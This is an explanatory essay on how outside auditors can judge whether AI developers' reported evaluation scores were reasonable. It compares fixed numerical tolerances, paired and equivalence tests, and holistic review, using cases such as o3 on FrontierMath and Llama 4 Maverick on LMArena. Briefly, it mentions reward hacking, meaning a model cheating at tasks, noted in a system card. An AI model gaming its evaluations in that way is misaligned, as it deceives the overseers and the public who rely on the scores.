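# Judging whether AI developers' reported evaluation results were reasonable: fixed thresholds and holistic judgement

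## What is being judged, and two ways of judging it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release and publish the results. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do (such as find a flaw in software) or what it tends to do (such as deceive its user), and they usually produce a score. Developers use these scores to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and customers, insurers and governments rely on them too. Because the developer that runs the tests also sells the model, outside auditors have started to check the work. They have to decide whether the published figures, and the conclusions the developer drew from them, were reasonable.

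An auditor can judge a reported result by a fixed numerical test, rerunning the evaluation and rejecting the report if the two scores differ by more than a set number of points. Or the auditor can look at all the evidence and ask whether a competent and honest evaluator could have reported what the developer reported. Lawyers have argued over the same choice for decades, mostly in fields far from AI. The argument has barely begun for AI, and Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

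### What an evaluation report contains

Developers publish most of their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. System cards from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, usually run to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on how the model handles harmful requests, whether users can trick it into complying with them, how often it makes things up, whether it obeys restrictions, how well people can monitor its reasoning, and what dangerous capabilities it has. Two outside bodies, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, supplied some of the tests of whether the model behaves as OpenAI intends.

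Much of the evidence in a card is not a score. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic's chapter on how well the model works on its own includes test results, but also a note on reward hacking (a model earning points by cheating at the task), a survey of the company's staff, and examples of the model falling short of human researchers and engineers. The chapter then covers outside testing and ends with a conclusion.

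System cards often omit methodological details, and sometimes even the names of the outside evaluators, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed outside assessment of AI as it stood in December 2025. These omissions make tests harder to repeat. A model's score depends partly on its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the evaluator tests it, so an auditor who has to guess at the harness is running a somewhat different test.

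### Who checks it

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party, with deep and secure access to non-public information, rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. By their account, nobody was yet doing this in full. Most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary user. A review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was among the nearest things to an audit. It examined a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models.

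Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard, according to which an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Conditions may soon improve for some evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's, though Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

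These arrangements are about to matter much more. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies voluntarily pledged to have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee it all. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial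 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, while California has chosen to regulate auditors but not to require developers to hire them, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Strictly, an auditor under the accord examines controls, and examines evaluation reports only where they bear on those controls. But assessing a system for monitoring a model's capabilities seems to require asking whether its measurements are sound, so the question of whether results were reasonable will probably come up anyway. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the accord does not specify what standards the auditors will apply or who will choose them.

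### The score, the ability claim and the risk conclusion

An auditor can judge three separate things in an evaluation report. The score is the number of tasks the model solved out of the total. The ability claim is an inference from the score about what the model can do outside the test. The risk conclusion is a further inference about whether the developer can acceptably release the model, given its safeguards.

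Astra shows how much a score, a claim about ability and a conclusion about risk can differ. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, against 78.5% for OpenAI's previous flagship. OpenAI also placed Astra at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The perfect score does not establish that ability, because ExploitBench starts from known flaws. Better evidence is that Astra found and used two unknown flaws during testing, and found and exploited others in a hardened browser in tests led by experts. On risk, OpenAI concluded that it could release the model widely provided that the public version refused advanced requests, such as writing code that demonstrates an attack.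 An auditor who reran ExploitBench and also got 100% would confirm the score but learn very little about the ability claim or the risk conclusion.

A developer may also change its risk conclusion for reasons that have little to do with capability scores. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

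Claims about ability can also be close calls. Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 fell short of the level it calls CB-2, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. To decide whether that conclusion was sound, an auditor has to ask whether a careful person could have reached it from the evidence, which rerunning a test can't establish.

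### An invented example

This invented example will help compare the two approaches. A developer tests a new model on 200 hacking tasks. The model solves 82, and the developer reports a score of 41%. Under the developer's policy, a score of 50% (100 tasks) calls for stronger safeguards. The developer therefore claims that the model lacks the hacking ability the policy guards against, and concludes that ordinary safeguards are enough. An auditor then reruns the same 200 tasks, and the model solves 96, or 48%.

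The auditor's score is seven points higher than the developer's. Both scores are below 50%, the auditor's by four tasks and the developer's by 18. Was the developer's report reasonable?

Under a threshold standard, the auditor judges the report against a numerical limit fixed in advance. The simplest kind is a tolerance, the largest gap the standard allows between the reported score and the auditor's score. The auditor would reject the report with a tolerance of five points but accept it with a tolerance of ten. A sensible tolerance would take into account how large a gap chance alone could produce. A standard can also set a limit for the ability claim, for example by letting a developer claim that a model is below the danger level only if its score is at least ten points below it. The 41% score would fall just short of that margin.

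Under a holistic standard, the auditor asks whether a competent and honest evaluator, with what the developer knew at the time, could have reported 41% and drawn those conclusions. The seven-point gap is one piece of evidence among many. The auditor would also want to know whether both runs used the same harness and how many attempts the model got at each task. Other factors are elicitation, which is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's full ability, and the developer's candour. A developer that ran the test once and published the settings would be judged differently from one that ran it five times and published the lowest score, even if both reported 41%.

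The 50% in the example is an action level, the point at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Developers also call action levels "thresholds", so they are easy to confuse with tolerances. An action level is used to judge how dangerous a model is, whereas a tolerance is used to judge the quality of a report. If a developer reports 62% and the auditor also gets 62%, the model is over the action level and the score is accurate. If the developer reports 10% and the auditor gets 30%, the model is well under the action level, but something has gone badly wrong with the report.

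Real action levels are often less precise than 50%. OpenAI describes its critical level in words, without a percentage. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company tightened security in August 2026, before it had finished testing Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. So deciding whether a score means a model has reached an action level can take judgement, whichever way the auditor judges the report.

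### Rules and standards in legal theory

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, since drivers know what it requires before they set out. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a court decides what speed was reasonable only after somebody has driven. In these terms, a threshold standard is a rule despite its name, and only a holistic standard is a standard.

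The economic analysis of this choice owes much to the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) argued that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for those who later judge their actions. The choice therefore depends partly on the number of cases. As an invented example, suppose experts need 500 hours to work out a sound tolerance and an auditor needs 10 hours to apply it to each report, while a holistic standard takes 50 hours to write and 60 hours to apply to each report. Both approaches take 590 hours for nine reports, and the tolerance takes less time for more than nine.

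But more varied tests raise the break-even point. If there are six kinds of test, covering hacking, biology, deception and so on, and each kind needs its own 500-hour study, the break-even point rises from nine reports to 59.

A single system card contains dozens of results, which favours rules, but they come from tests with little in common. The tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's scores on ExploitBench rose from 78.5% to the maximum between one flagship model and the next, so a tolerance that experts had worked out for the older range of scores would soon have become obsolete. The theory helps identify what to count, but it doesn't settle whether rules are better for AI evaluation in general. A threshold seems most attractive for a stable test that many developers run in the same way.

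Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. A developer that knows of a five-point tolerance can repeat its own test before publishing and check whether the scores stay within it. Under a holistic standard, it has to predict what a future auditor will think.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats precision and timing as separate questions, and either approach here can be crude or precise. A tolerance can be a single figure for every test, or a long table with different figures for different kinds and sizes of test. Both are rules, because their content is set in advance. A holistic reviewer may also reach a precise finding, such as that a gap of more than four points was too large for this test with these settings, but the developer learns that figure only afterwards.

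### False alarms and misses

Under either kind of standard, an auditor can reject a reasonable report (a false alarm) or accept an unreasonable one (a miss). Lawyers recognize the same problem in overinclusive rules, which prohibit conduct they should allow, and underinclusive rules, which allow conduct they should prohibit. Holistic reviewers can raise a false alarm because they distrust a sound but unfamiliar method, or miss an unreasonable report because they believe a fluent explanation.

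Widening a tolerance usually means rejecting fewer reasonable reports (false alarms) but accepting more unreasonable ones (misses). If 90 of 100 reports are reasonable, auditors using a five-point tolerance might reject 18 of the reasonable reports and 8 of the 10 unreasonable ones. They would miss only two, but 18 of their 26 rejections, or 69%, would be false alarms. With a ten-point tolerance, they might reject only two reasonable reports and four unreasonable ones, leaving six misses. Which result is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm can delay a release and damage an honest developer's reputation. After a miss, people may go on relying on a figure that understates what a model can do, which could be much worse if the model is good at hacking.

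In the invented case, if the developer's 41% was a reasonable figure to report, the five-point tolerance produced a false alarm. If it was not, the ten-point tolerance produced a miss. We cannot tell from the scores alone which happened.

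## Rerunning an evaluation and setting a numerical tolerance

To apply a tolerance, an auditor needs to obtain the model and the settings, rerun the evaluation, and compare the new score with the developer's. The arithmetic is simple, but getting the settings right and choosing the limit are hard. In the invented case of 41% against 48%, whether the difference is within the tolerance depends on the limit chosen.

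### Getting a second score

The details needed to repeat a test are often missing outside system cards too. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the prompt template or the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words).

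Small differences in scoring settings can change a result a lot. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored one model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the rule that picks out the final answer from the text. The score went from 23.2% to 56.6%. An auditor using the wrong rule would have measured a gap of 33 points and learned nothing about the developer's honesty. The auditor therefore needs the exact version of the model, the harness, the grading code and the result on every task, and much of this has to come from the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels of assurance.

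One rerun may not be enough either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools, all with the same 95 tasks and configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation came from the grader, an AI model that wrote new marking criteria on each run. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs with the same setup would differ by more than five points about half the time, and by more than ten points about a fifth of the time.

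An auditor could let the tolerance depend on this variation. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes such a procedure for checking numbers in scientific papers. The checker runs the code once and accepts the published value if the new one matches it after rounding. Otherwise, the checker runs the code twice more, calculates a tolerance interval from the three values, and accepts the published value if it falls inside. The interval is wider when the results vary more. The weakness is that a published value passes easily when the test is erratic, and three values are very few for estimating the variation.

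### The standard error and the unpaired test

Most statistical limits start from the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by imagining that the tasks in a test are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, then

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

The developer's score of 41% on 200 tasks has a standard error of √(0.41 × 0.59 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The auditor's 48% also has a standard error of 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the developer's runs from about 34% to 48%.

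This formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 200 hacking tasks consisted of five tasks on each of 40 programs, success on one task would make success on the others for that program more likely, and the test would provide less information than 200 independent tasks. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

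To compare two scores, an auditor can divide the gap by the combined standard error:

z = (auditor's score − developer's score) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here the combined standard error is 5.0 points, so z is 7 / 5.0, or about 1.4. By convention, an auditor rejects a report if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a result that chance alone would produce 5% of the time. A z of 1.4 is well within these limits, so the developer's report passes. Any gap up to 9.7 points would have passed.

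### The paired test

The unpaired calculation throws away something important, which is that both runs used the same 200 tasks. Suppose the developer hands over its result for each task, and the auditor lines them up with its own:

| | Auditor's run solved it | Auditor's run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's run solved it | 70 | 12 |
| Developer's run failed | 26 | 92 |

The two runs agree on 162 tasks, which contribute nothing to the gap. They disagree on 38. If the runs were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and about 19 would go each way. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted it for language models. With b tasks solved only by the auditor and c only by the developer,

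z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

This gives 14 / √38, or about 2.3, and the report fails. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

Some versions of the test are more cautious. *LLMAdBench* (2026) subtracts one from the difference before dividing, which lowers z to 2.1. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) calculates the coin-toss probability exactly when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. In the invented case the exact probability is 3.4%, so the report fails whichever version the auditor uses.

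The two tests give different results for the same seven-point gap because the unpaired formula allows for the possibility that one run got easier tasks than the other, which can't have happened here. Removing that allowance cuts the standard error of the gap from 5.0 points to 3.1. The reduction can be larger when the runs' results match more often. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical comparison between a model and a compressed version of it.

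The verdict also depends on how many tasks the runs disagree on. If they had disagreed on 60 tasks, 37 one way and 23 the other, the scores would still be seven points apart, but z would be 1.8 and the report would pass.

This gives developers a reason to withhold their task-by-task results. A developer that publishes only "41%" passes, because the auditor can run only the unpaired test, but it would fail the paired test if it shared those results. So a standard that uses paired tests has to require them. Developers seem unlikely to volunteer them. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claim.

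The flat five-point tolerance also rejects the report, but it is cruder because it ignores the number of tasks. If an honest rerun differs from the original on 19% of tasks, as here, a five-point limit would reject about 10% of honest reports on a 200-task test and about 40% on a 50-task test. On a 2,000-task test it would reject almost none, but it would also accept a real four-point discrepancy that a paired test would easily detect.

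Kübler and colleagues reran a Llama model on 25,282 questions with the randomness switched off. Repeating the identical command changed the result on 1.3% of questions, and hardware or software changes that should have made no difference altered up to 2.8%, but the overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points. A compressed version of the model then scored 0.79 points lower. A fixed two-point limit would have missed this drop, but the paired test gave about a 1 in 60,000 probability of a drop that large occurring by chance. For other tests, a two-point limit would be far too strict. Reuel and colleagues used a 5% limit to flag disagreements between published results. Among groups of results that several organisations had reported for the same metric, 51.9% exceeded the limit. The organisations may have used different harnesses or budgets, so this doesn't show that half of the scores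 were wrong.

### Epoch AI's check of eight developers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has applied a statistical limit to real developers' scores. It used GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, and picked the best model from each of eight developers for which it had run the test itself. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) | z |
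|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

Epoch AI used a one-sample z-test at the usual 5% significance level, treating its own score as the true value and dividing each gap by its own standard error. All eight reports passed comfortably. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so its figure came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

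I think the data support a slightly weaker claim, that none of these developers overstated its score by a lot on this benchmark. With standard errors between 2.0 and 3.2 points, the test accepts any gap below about 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. At a standard error of 2.7 points, a developer that inflated its score by five points would pass slightly more than half the time.

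The method also ignores chance variation in the developer's own score. If that score were equally noisy and independent of Epoch AI's, the limits should be about 5.5 to 8.9 points, and the test as Epoch AI ran it would reject around 17% of honest reports instead of 5%. Another error makes the limits too wide. For DeepSeek R1, the standard-error formula with 198 questions gives 3.2 points, exactly Epoch AI's figure, which suggests that Epoch AI included the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. But the developers presumably used the same questions, so that variation should mostly cancel out when the scores are compared. Without the developers' results for each question, nobody can say which error is larger.

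### Requiring proof of agreement

With all of these tests, a bad rerun makes a report more likely to pass. Suppose the auditor and the developer each test a model on only 20 tasks, and the developer gets 40% while the auditor gets 65%. The gap is 25 points, but the unpaired z is only 1.6, so the report passes. With so few tasks, the test would miss almost any difference. Singh points out that failing to find evidence that two models differ is not evidence that they are equivalent.

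An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor starts by assuming that the true gap is at least as large as some margin m, and accepts the report only if the data rule this out in both directions. The usual method is two one-sided tests. If d is the observed gap, the report passes when

(d + m) / SE > 1.645 and (d − m) / SE < −1.645

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie between −m and +m. In the invented case, the paired standard error is 3.0 points and the interval runs from 2.0 to 12.0 points. The report therefore fails with a margin of either five or ten points, even though it would pass under a flat ten-point tolerance.

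| Test applied to the same two runs | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tolerance of 5 points | gap of 7 | reject |
| Flat tolerance of 10 points | gap of 7 | accept |
| Unpaired test at 5% | z = 1.4 | accept |
| Paired test at 5% | z = 2.3 | reject |
| Equivalence within 5 points | interval 2.0 to 12.0 | reject |
| Equivalence within 10 points | interval 2.0 to 12.0 | reject |

Drug regulators have relied on equivalence tests for decades. *Bioequivalence* traces their concern to the early 1970s, when reports appeared of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug, and it became clear that two tablets with the same dose could deliver different amounts of the drug to the body. A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States now usually gives volunteers both the generic and the original, in random order, and measures how much of each reaches the blood. *Statistical and regulatory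 considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* puts the usual number of volunteers between 18 and 60.

Under the approach that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted in 1992, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages has to lie between 80% and 125%. (The upper limit is 1 divided by 80%, so it makes no difference which drug comes first in the ratio.) A generic that delivers 105% as much as the original, with an interval of 92% to 120%, would pass. A generic that delivers exactly 100%, but whose small study gives an interval of 75% to 133%, would fail even though its average is closer to the original's.

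As a result, the company has a reason to run a large and careful study. FDA's draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) says the applicant is responsible for designing a study with enough statistical power. A developer facing a test for differences has the opposite incentive, because a small, noisy evaluation makes a difference harder to detect. AI auditors could also copy a rule from FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), which tells applicants for generic approval that they must submit their failed studies as well as the successful one. That makes it harder to repeat a study until it passes and hide the failures.

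An equivalence test can be more lenient than a test for differences. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle. Paired tests found a difference between the languages for four models, but an equivalence test with a ten-point margin passed all 12 models it covered, including those four, whose gaps were at most 4.8 points. With enough data, a test for differences will detect gaps too small to matter, while an equivalence test with a sensible margin will accept them.

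Somebody has to choose the margin, because statistics alone can't determine it. The FDA's 2022 draft attributes the 80% to 125% range to "a clinical judgment" about which products should be kept off the market. For drugs where small differences in dose can be life-threatening, the agency recommends adjusting the limits to how much the original drug itself varies. The final version, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), is not binding, so it leaves room for alternatives. In AI research, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justified a margin of three points out of 100 partly by comparing it with how much human raters disagree. For a dangerous ability, it is more natural to base the margin on the size of error that would change a decision about safeguards. None of Singh's 16 claims of equivalence had a margin stated in advance.

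### How many tasks a rerun needs

A test's power is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size when the gap is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which still means missing one real gap in five. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of tasks this requires for a paired test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here δ is the gap the auditor wants to detect and v is the variance of the difference between the two runs on a single task. In the invented case v is about 0.185, so detecting a true gap of seven points takes 297 tasks with the paired test and 787 with the unpaired test. With only 200 tasks, the paired test would detect a true seven-point gap only about 62% of the time. The reduction from pairing is fairly typical. Across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required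 a median of 2.15 times as many questions.

Even a very large test can be too small to reliably tell apart models with similar scores. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power. The number rose to six when the analysis accounted for questions on the same subject being related.

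Equivalence is more expensive to prove. Singh gives the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

where d is now the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. With 19% disagreement and a five-point margin, this comes to 470 tasks. Singh describes this as 80% power when there is no true gap, but that looks too optimistic. An honest report can fail on either side, so at 470 tasks it would pass only about 60% of the time. To get to 80%, the 0.84 has to become 1.28, and the number of tasks rises to 651.

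With 200 tasks, the developer in the invented case had almost no chance of showing equivalence within five points. Even if both runs had scored exactly 41%, with 19 disagreements each way, the 90% interval would have run from −5.1 to +5.1 points, just outside the margin. A standard that requires equivalence therefore needs a minimum test size, or accurate reports will fail too. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. For GPQA questions and a two-point margin, Singh's formula gives 749 questions, using the disagreement typical of compressed models, but GPQA Diamond has only 198.

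When no more tasks exist, an auditor can run the same ones repeatedly. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that for one group of models, the safety score from a single run differed by an average of 8.3 points from the score over ten runs, on a scale of 0 to 100. With nine runs, the average difference fell to 0.9 points, partly because the nine runs were drawn from the same ten.

But the auditor can repeat only its own side of the comparison, so a developer that runs its test once permanently limits how closely anyone can check the result. In Miller's example, two different models each answer 198 questions once, and the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question from each model bring this down to 7.5. In a rerun both sides test the same model, so the variation that comes from different questions being hard for different models should disappear. On Miller's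 assumptions about how random the answers are, the detectable gap would then be 11.5 points with one run each and 3.6 with ten runs each. If the developer ran the test once and the auditor ran it ten times, the gap would be 8.5 points, and further reruns by the auditor could not bring it below 8.1.

### Testing many benchmarks at once

With a 5% limit, one honest report in 20 fails by chance. If an auditor reruns 30 independent evaluations from a system card, all reported honestly, there is a 79% chance that at least one will fail.

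The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 tests, z would have to exceed about 3.1, so the invented developer's 2.3 would pass. The Holm procedure, which *LLMAdBench* uses, is slightly less strict. The auditor sorts the results from most to least suspicious, compares the first with 5% divided by 30, the second with 5% divided by 29, and so on, stopping at the first one that passes. Both corrections lead to more misses. Under the simple correction, the gap on the 200-task test would have to be nearly ten points before the auditor could reject that result.

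Corrections of this kind are also poor at catching a developer that shifts every score slightly in its favour. Suppose each of ten reports is wrong by three points in the same direction, on tests like the invented one. Each has a z of about 1 and passes. If the auditor pools the disagreements as one large test, z is 3.1.

Kübler and colleagues recommend pooling for this purpose, together with two other methods. One takes the worst result and uses simulation to estimate how bad the worst of that many results would be by chance. The other, Fisher's method, combines the probabilities from all the tests. Pooling works best when the problem is spread across many benchmarks, the worst-result test works best when only one is affected, and Fisher's method works reasonably well in both cases. They suggest flagging a model if any of the three methods gives a positive result. This could raise the false-alarm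 rate to as much as three times the nominal level, though in their experiments it was usually lower. An auditor would need to choose the methods before seeing the results, so that it couldn't pick whichever gave the verdict it wanted.

### One-sided limits

Developers have reason to overstate scores that help sell a model and to understate scores that might trigger costly safeguards. For the invented hacking test, the worry is under-reporting, so the auditor could use a one-sided limit and reject the report only if the auditor's score is too far above the developer's.

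A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when z exceeds 1.645 instead of 1.96. This makes it more sensitive in the direction that matters, and on the paired figures the largest acceptable gap falls from 6.0 points to 5.1. In the invented case, the report still passes the unpaired test and fails the paired one. The auditor has to choose the direction in advance. An auditor that first looks at which score is higher and then tests in that direction will reject 10% of honest reports while believing the rate is 5%.

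The burden of proof can also be one-sided. The auditor would accept the report only if the data ruled out under-reporting by more than some margin, and would not object if the developer's score was too high. The interval in the invented case extends up to 12.0 points, so the developer would fail this test with any smaller margin.

The same calculation applies to the action level of 50%. The developer's 41%, taken alone, has a one-sided 95% upper limit of 46.7%, which is below the action level. The auditor's 48% has an upper limit of 53.8%, which is above it. The claim that the model is below the action level therefore looks well supported on the developer's run but not on the auditor's.

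## Why matching scores can mislead and differing scores can be fair

A statistical limit accounts for chance, but large gaps between published scores often have other causes. Two honest scores can be far apart because the developer and the auditor tested different versions of a model, gave it different tools, or let it work for different lengths of time. Copying the developer's set-up exactly removes these differences, but the two scores can then agree while both are badly wrong.

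### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a model called o3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that o3 could get over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Chen added that every product then available scored below 2%. According to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025 for the model OpenAI had by then released, which scored about 10%.

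Chance can't explain the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. If OpenAI's figure was 25% of 180 problems and Epoch AI's was 10% of 290, the unpaired z-score is about 4.1. A ten-point tolerance would also reject the report.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the gap may have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and the later one 290. If the larger set contained the smaller one, the change of problems can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved, which is 15.5% of 290, so the same system would have scored at least 15.5% on the larger set even if it failed every added problem.

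The model had changed as well. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's Wenda Zhou as saying that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more generally useful. Better evidence comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tested both versions on its own puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with far more, while the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that these were different models and that customers could not get the December level of compute.

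The 25% therefore looks like a reasonable score for the system OpenAI tested, especially as Chen mentioned the heavy compute. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, in line with what Epoch AI later found. The comparison with rivals was weaker because it set an unreleased model with unusual resources against products already on sale. Anyone who expected the o3 sold in April to score 25% would also have been disappointed. Someone applying a tolerance would reject the result without distinguishing between these issues.

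### Which version of the model, and of the report

Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, shows the opposite problem. An auditor could have reproduced its reported score, but the score came from a different version of the model than the one Meta released. LMArena runs a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta entered a version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked around 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

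LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which The Decoder (2025) reported that the entry gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. The same entry would probably have ranked near the top again if the vote had been rerun. Maverick also passed Epoch AI's check on GPQA Diamond, so a developer can report one result accurately and give a misleading impression with another in the same release.

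Meta had a partial defence, because LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and the model's name included the word "experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But readers had no notice that the ranking did not apply to the model they could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and announced that it was changing its policies. The score was real, but the claim about ability that most readers took from it was false.

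Checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model can differ in ability even when they share a name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete a simulated network called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. An auditor who tested the newer checkpoint and found more ability than the developer had reported could wrongly conclude that the developer's earlier tests were careless.

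Published reports can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's announcement of Astra. A score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. If an auditor's own run had given 81%, the first figure would have fallen outside a five-point tolerance and the other two within it. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal, but that doesn't explain changes after publication. Whether auditors use a fixed threshold or holistic judgement, they need to specify which version of the report they are judging.

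### The harness and the connection to the model

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The way an evaluator connects to the model can change scores even more. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one. Epoch AI also found that some companies hosting open models returned empty or cut-off answers, which count as failures. An auditor who used one of those hosts could blame the developer for a fault in the auditor's own connection.

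Scores on simple tests are less sensitive to how the test is run. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature on GPQA Diamond, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could produce. A tolerance is therefore easier to defend for a multiple-choice test than for one in which a model spends hours using tools. These longer tests are also the worst documented. Reuel and colleagues found that none of the results they collected for such tests recorded the limits on the run.

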